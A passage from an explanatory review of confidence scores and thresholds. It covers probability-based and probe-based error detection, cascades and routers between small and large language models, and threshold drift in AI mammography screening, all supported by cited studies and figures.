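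Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities, cut that ECE to 0.021. But the AUROC stays at 0.599 as long as the curve rises with confidence.

### Longer answers

The probability of an $N$-token answer is the product of its token probabilities, $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N$, which shrinks with length regardless of quality. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.36 for 20 tokens and 0.006 for 100, so a threshold on it would mostly select short answers.

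The usual correction is to take the geometric mean,

$$\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Bigr)^{1/N},$$

which is the reciprocal of a quantity called perplexity. It equals 0.95 for both answers in the example. But averaging can hide the one token that matters. Suppose a 100-token answer has 99 routine tokens at 0.99 and a drug dose at 0.10. Its geometric mean is 0.968, which is higher than that of an answer with every token at 0.95.

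A model may also split its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It is Paris", so that neither gets a high probability even though their combined probability is high. Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Confident or Seek Stronger* that such scores partly measure how a claim is phrased. One alternative they tested, p(True), is the probability the model gives the token "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. It ranked one small model's errors well on arithmetic problems but failed on common-sense questions.

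Correcting for length can also discard useful information. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, cite findings that wrong chains of reasoning tend to be longer than right ones, so a low product of token probabilities may flag an error because the text is long. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that average token entropy was close to zero for both right and wrong answers in the small models it tested, so a threshold on that average cannot reliably separate them.

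Davidov and colleagues train a small network, or probe, on the model's hidden states (its internal activations) instead of combining token probabilities. After each token, the probe estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, and generation stops when this estimate falls below the value of abstaining. On competition mathematics, a Qwen2.5 model was right on 43% of all problems and on 91% of the tenth on which it did not abstain, compared with 75% for the best rival rule. For a weaker Phi-3 model, accuracy rose from 16% to 64%, compared with 34% for the rivals. Training the probe requires problems with checkable answers, which are available in mathematics but not in most conversation.

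### Cascades from a small model to a larger one

A cascade gains only when the larger model corrects the smaller one, as the ideal deferral rule requires. Hossen and colleagues tested this directly on questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, using three pairs of models, each with a small model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and a larger one of 3 to 4 billion. They scored each question by the gap between the two most probable answer letters. In the table, correction AUC is the chance that a question the larger model would correct has a smaller gap than one it would not. The gain is measured against sending a random half of the questions to the larger model.

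| Task | Small model's accuracy | Large model's accuracy | Mean correction AUC | Gain at 50% escalation (points) | Both models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 54–75% | 83–86% | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 | 11–12% |
| Reading comprehension | 37–49% | 63–74% | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 | 21–28% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 15–21% | 24–29% | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 | 64–67% |

On topic classification, the Qwen3 pair reached 83.2% accuracy while sending half the questions to the large model, and the large model alone reached 84.3%. On knowledge and reasoning, confidence was almost useless for routing. Even among the fifth of answers with the widest gap, the small models were wrong 63–86% of the time, and the larger models corrected only 16–22% of those errors. A perfect router would still have reached 33–36% accuracy, compared with 20–25% for the confidence router. These results fit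 Plaut and colleagues' finding that when models do badly on a task, their confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones poorly.

A model's accuracy can be too low for any confidence score to meet a target, even when the model answers only a small share of cases. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, asked eight small language models to diagnose patients from their recorded symptoms. On ultra-rare diseases, the first suggestion was right at most 4.6% of the time. If a perfect score ranked every correct diagnosis first, accuracy on the top 10% of cases would still be at most 46%, short of a 50% target.

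Energy savings depend on which questions go to the larger model as well as how many. With a quarter of the questions escalated, Hossen and colleagues measured 26–63% less energy use than with the large model alone. With half escalated, the results ranged from 37% less energy use to slightly more, because the confidence router sometimes escalated unusually long inputs.

The router also escalated questions in some languages more often than in others. When it escalated 50% of questions overall, the highest and lowest rates by language differed by up to 30 percentage points. English had the fewest escalations in five of nine settings. Giving every language the same escalation quota removed the difference and hardly changed overall accuracy. An operator who uses one threshold for all languages should therefore expect the bill to change when the mix of languages does, even if the model and the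 questions stay the same.

Other cascades have used scores from trained probes or other sources:

- In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a probe predicts before the answer begins whether a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model will succeed. Sending the doubtful problems to a 20-billion-parameter model matched that model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost.
- *HARISSA* (2026) adds a check after the answer. On medical examination questions its cascade was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a version that decided only beforehand and took about as long.
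- *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades that grade student work. The Claude pair came close to the large model's agreement with human graders while escalating 7% of decisions. The Gemini pair cut costs by 81% but did not close the accuracy gap.

Comparing the confidence of two models is harder than thresholding one. HARISSA's probes are calibrated separately for each model size, yet running every size and keeping the answer with the highest score beat the largest model by only 1.3 points and took about twice as long. A perfect choice among the answers would have gained 7 points. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports more positive results from routing between Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters by the difference in their confidence. Calibrating that confidence improved the cascade on every dataset. Calibration can matter when comparing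 two models, unlike when thresholding one, because it puts their scores on the same scale, but it does not add information about which model is right on a given question.

### Routers on unfamiliar tasks

Many routers learn from past questions which model tends to do well on which kind of question, without using the answering model's probabilities. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten such routers on 21 datasets and 33 models, training and testing on the same datasets. The best gained 4% in accuracy over always using GPT-5, the strongest single model in the test, or matched it at 31.7% lower cost. Several did not beat GPT-5. OpenRouter, a commercial router, was 24.7% less accurate, although it chose from a different pool of models.

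The leading routers did about as well as a rule that sends each dataset to the model that performs best on it. This suggests they mostly identify the kind of task, which doesn't help when the task is new.

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested that case by holding out one family of tasks at a time, such as grade-school mathematics, and routing its questions with a router that had learned only from the other families. They measured answer quality minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 penalty sizes.

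| Rule for an unseen task family | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| 100 most similar questions, by meaning of the text | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| 100 most similar questions, by a language model's hidden states | 0.701 | 0.773 |
| Weighted average over task families, by hidden states | 0.716 | 0.777 |

When a question's family is missing from the training data, searching by meaning fails because about 80% of the question's nearest neighbours come from a single other family with a similar topic or format, and that family's results are rarely the best predictor of which model to use. Hidden states more often retrieve questions with the same answer format, though Torti and colleagues found that this does not explain all of the improvement.

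Other tests on new material agree that strong results on familiar tasks can vanish:

- In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), two learned routers averaged 44.6 and 52.5 points on three unseen tasks, compared with 64.5 for always using the largest model. On one task both scored below the smallest model. The paper's own router reached 66.1.
- *LLM Router* (2026) trained routers on science questions and tested them on humanities and social science. Compared with training on the full mix of subjects, the losses ran from 0.4 to 5.7 points. GraphRouter, the best of the six with full training, fell from 91.3% to 85.6% and dropped to fourth place, while a router using hidden states fell only from 88.9% to 88.2%. All the questions came from one benchmark, so this is a mild shift.
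- *SeLMRoute* (2026) found that its router carried over to unseen datasets when training had included related tasks, and that whole unseen domains were harder.

None of these comparisons includes the small model's own top probability. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does compare learned routers with scores taken from the output, measuring how well each score predicts whether the small model will answer correctly.

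| Score | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two leading probabilities | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| Entropy | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Largest logit | 49.7% | 49.3% |
| Disagreement in meaning between sampled answers | 57.3% | 54.8% |
| Network trained on text embeddings | 59.5% | 55.2% |
| Probe trained on hidden states | 68.7% | 65.5% |

The probe lost 3.2 points on unfamiliar tasks but stayed well ahead. Its lead varied by subject, with an AUROC of 74% on mathematics and only 58% on humanities questions. Wu and colleagues argue that output probabilities do poorly because the softmax makes them overconfident. That explanation is doubtful, because the largest logit, which is taken before the softmax, did no better.

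The near-chance figures also conflict with results from other benchmarks. Plaut and colleagues found that the probabilities ranked answers usefully on multiple-choice questions. Chuang and colleagues tested eight scores with eight small models on 14 datasets, and perplexity was among the three best. The other two were probes, one of them trained without data from the test task. Asking the model to state its confidence in words consistently gave poor results. So a probe trained on varied tasks has the better record on new tasks, while the usefulness of the plain probability depends heavily on the model, the task and the token it comes from.

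Chuang and colleagues also tested whether a threshold can be set without any data from the new task. They chose thresholds on 13 datasets and applied them to a fourteenth. The resulting curves of accuracy against share of questions routed closely matched those from the fourteenth dataset's own data, because each model's confidence scores had nearly the same distribution on every dataset. This makes it easier to plan how many questions the large model will receive. But if a new task is much harder and the scores hardly change, the small model will keep the same share of questions and get more of them wrong.

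*Local or Escalate?* (2026) studies spoken assistants that hand difficult requests to a larger model. It fixes one threshold per language in advance and warns that the share of requests sent to the larger model can also drift from the budget when the requests change.

### Thresholds in breast-cancer screening

Separate evidence comes from clinical classifiers that run on images from working hospitals. In breast-cancer screening, the software gives each mammogram a score for suspected cancer. Screening programs use a threshold on the score to flag women for recall (further tests) or to decide how much attention radiologists give the images. If the score is a probability, clearing every woman below 0.02 is the same as accepting the answer "healthy" at a top probability above 0.98.

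The clearest documented case of threshold drift comes from de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*. They ran a commercial algorithm on three years of mammograms from a UK regional screening programme. After a software upgrade on the mammography equipment, the share of women the algorithm would have recalled roughly tripled, although the algorithm and its threshold had not changed.

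The researchers corrected this with a separate threshold for each version of the equipment's software. The algorithm's recall rate was 47.7% with the old threshold and 13.0% with the new ones. With the new thresholds, it would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers the screening programme had found, and 47 of the 138 whose cancers appeared between screening rounds. The scores were evidently still useful for finding cancers, and much of the problem was the threshold.

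De Vries and colleagues used past images, so the drift did not affect any patient, but the study also can't show how quickly a clinic would have noticed it. A clinic would be unlikely to miss a tripled recall rate, but it might mistake a rise of a tenth for ordinary variation.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a later British study, evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services. The system found more cancers than the first radiologist to read the images (a sensitivity of 54.1% against 43.7%), with slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran it live at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without letting it influence care. This trial showed, before anyone relied on the software, that the distribution had shifted and the threshold needed recalibrating.

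Published results from routine use are good. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites. With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 37.4 per 1,000. Without it, they found 5.7 and recalled 38.3. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affect the comparison.

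*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published up to 2025, reports that recall fell by a fifth in Denmark and rose by 13% in Spain. It attributes such differences between programmes to their triage thresholds and how they settle disagreements between the software and radiologists, not to the algorithm. Savings in reading time, such as the 44.2% in the MASAI trial, also depend largely on the threshold the operator chose, and do not show that the same threshold would suit another clinic.

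Changing the score sometimes helps more than moving the threshold. Jiang and colleagues tested Exomiser, a tool that clinicians use to rank genes that might explain a rare disease, on published patient records. Its top score did not reliably distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Keeping only the tenth of ultra-rare cases with the widest gap between the first and second candidates' scores raised accuracy from 13.3% to 29.0%. Exomiser's raw scores can rise or fall together for all candidates in a case, and using the gap cancels this shared change. A classifier's top softmax probability doesn't have this fault, because softmax already cancels any amount added equally to every logit. Jiang and colleagues prove that one cannot tell from unlabelled scores alone whether switching to the gap will help.

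### Errors among the cases nobody checks

Clinics can count referrals the same day, but selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases, takes longer to measure because those cases get the least checking. When the programme recalls a woman, further tests soon show whether the recall was justified. If it clears a woman who has cancer, the clinic may not find out until she develops symptoms or has her next screening.

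Correct labels therefore arrive years late. The British evaluation of Google's system needed 39 months of follow-up. De Vries and colleagues studied a shorter period, and it included a software upgrade. A clinic's equipment may therefore change before the clinic knows how well a threshold worked.

Checking a random sample of cleared cases would help, but errors are rare, so the sample must be large. If one cleared woman in 1,000 has a cancer, a clinic must examine about 3,000 cleared women for a 95% chance of finding at least one cancer. A second radiologist's opinion is quicker to get than follow-up, but radiologists miss some of the same cancers as the classifier.

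Published reports also can't show how often thresholds drift. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* points out that most studies test one algorithm at one site with one make of machine, so they never include a change of equipment. Both British cases were discovered because researchers were evaluating the software. A clinic that resets a threshold after a bad week, or stops using the product, has little reason to publish a paper about it.
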